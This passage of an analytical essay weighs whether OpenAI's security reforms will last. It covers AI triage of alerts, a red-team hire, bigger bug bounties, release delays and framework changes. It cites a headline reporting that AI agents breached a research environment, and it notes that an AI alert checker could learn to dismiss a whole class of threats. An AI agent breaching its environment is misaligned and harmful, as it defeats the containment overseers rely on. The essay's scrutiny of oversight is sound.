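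OpenAI also now uses AI to do the first check of almost all its security alerts, while people remain responsible for decisions with serious consequences, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. This may help with the boredom that leads human guards to miss rare threats. But if the software wrongly learns to dismiss one kind of alert, it will dismiss every alert of that kind.

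In early November OpenAI announced its next "internal security sprint". It hired Cathedral Systems, the company that had just broken into Anthropic, to test its defences, and more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of the most serious flaws. The top reward is now $172,000, including bonuses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). The announcement came after Reuters asked the company about its employees' complaints, so bad publicity may have influenced the timing.

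All this fits the usual pattern of spending after a shock, but a company starting a lasting reform would probably also begin with a burst of activity. Public statements can't show whether the change will last either. In an earlier statement, *Security on the path to AGI*, OpenAI called security "a cornerstone" of projects such as Stargate, its data centre programme.

The delays to training and releases are stronger evidence, because they cost money and give competitors time to catch up. OpenAI did sacrifice some speed, which counters part of DePue's criticism. But it did so while journalists, officials and the White House were paying close attention. A similar delay without that attention, and with a rival about to release a better model, would be better evidence of its priorities.

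One sign to watch is how long engineers stay in security work. If a company moves 100 engineers to security for three months, they provide 25 engineer-years of work, which a permanent team of 25 would provide every year. Readers can learn little from hearing that a quarter of the production engineers moved to security unless the company also says when they will go back and who will maintain what they built.

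The written rules will be easier for outsiders to check. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggested that the bigger test was whether the next Preparedness Framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent. It will also matter whether OpenAI keeps them in later versions after one has delayed something important.

Investors may soon add to the pressure on AI companies, which could either strengthen or weaken security. OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning to sell shares to the public, at expected valuations of more than $1 trillion each, and Reuters reports that extra security could complicate those plans by slowing development. But a public company has more to lose from a theft that its shareholders hear about. Much will depend on whether investors ask about security before they buy.

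Inside OpenAI, the clearest sign would be what happens to the next employee who asks for more monitoring a week before a release. The company could record such requests and let the board's safety committee see every refusal, with the name of the executive who made it.
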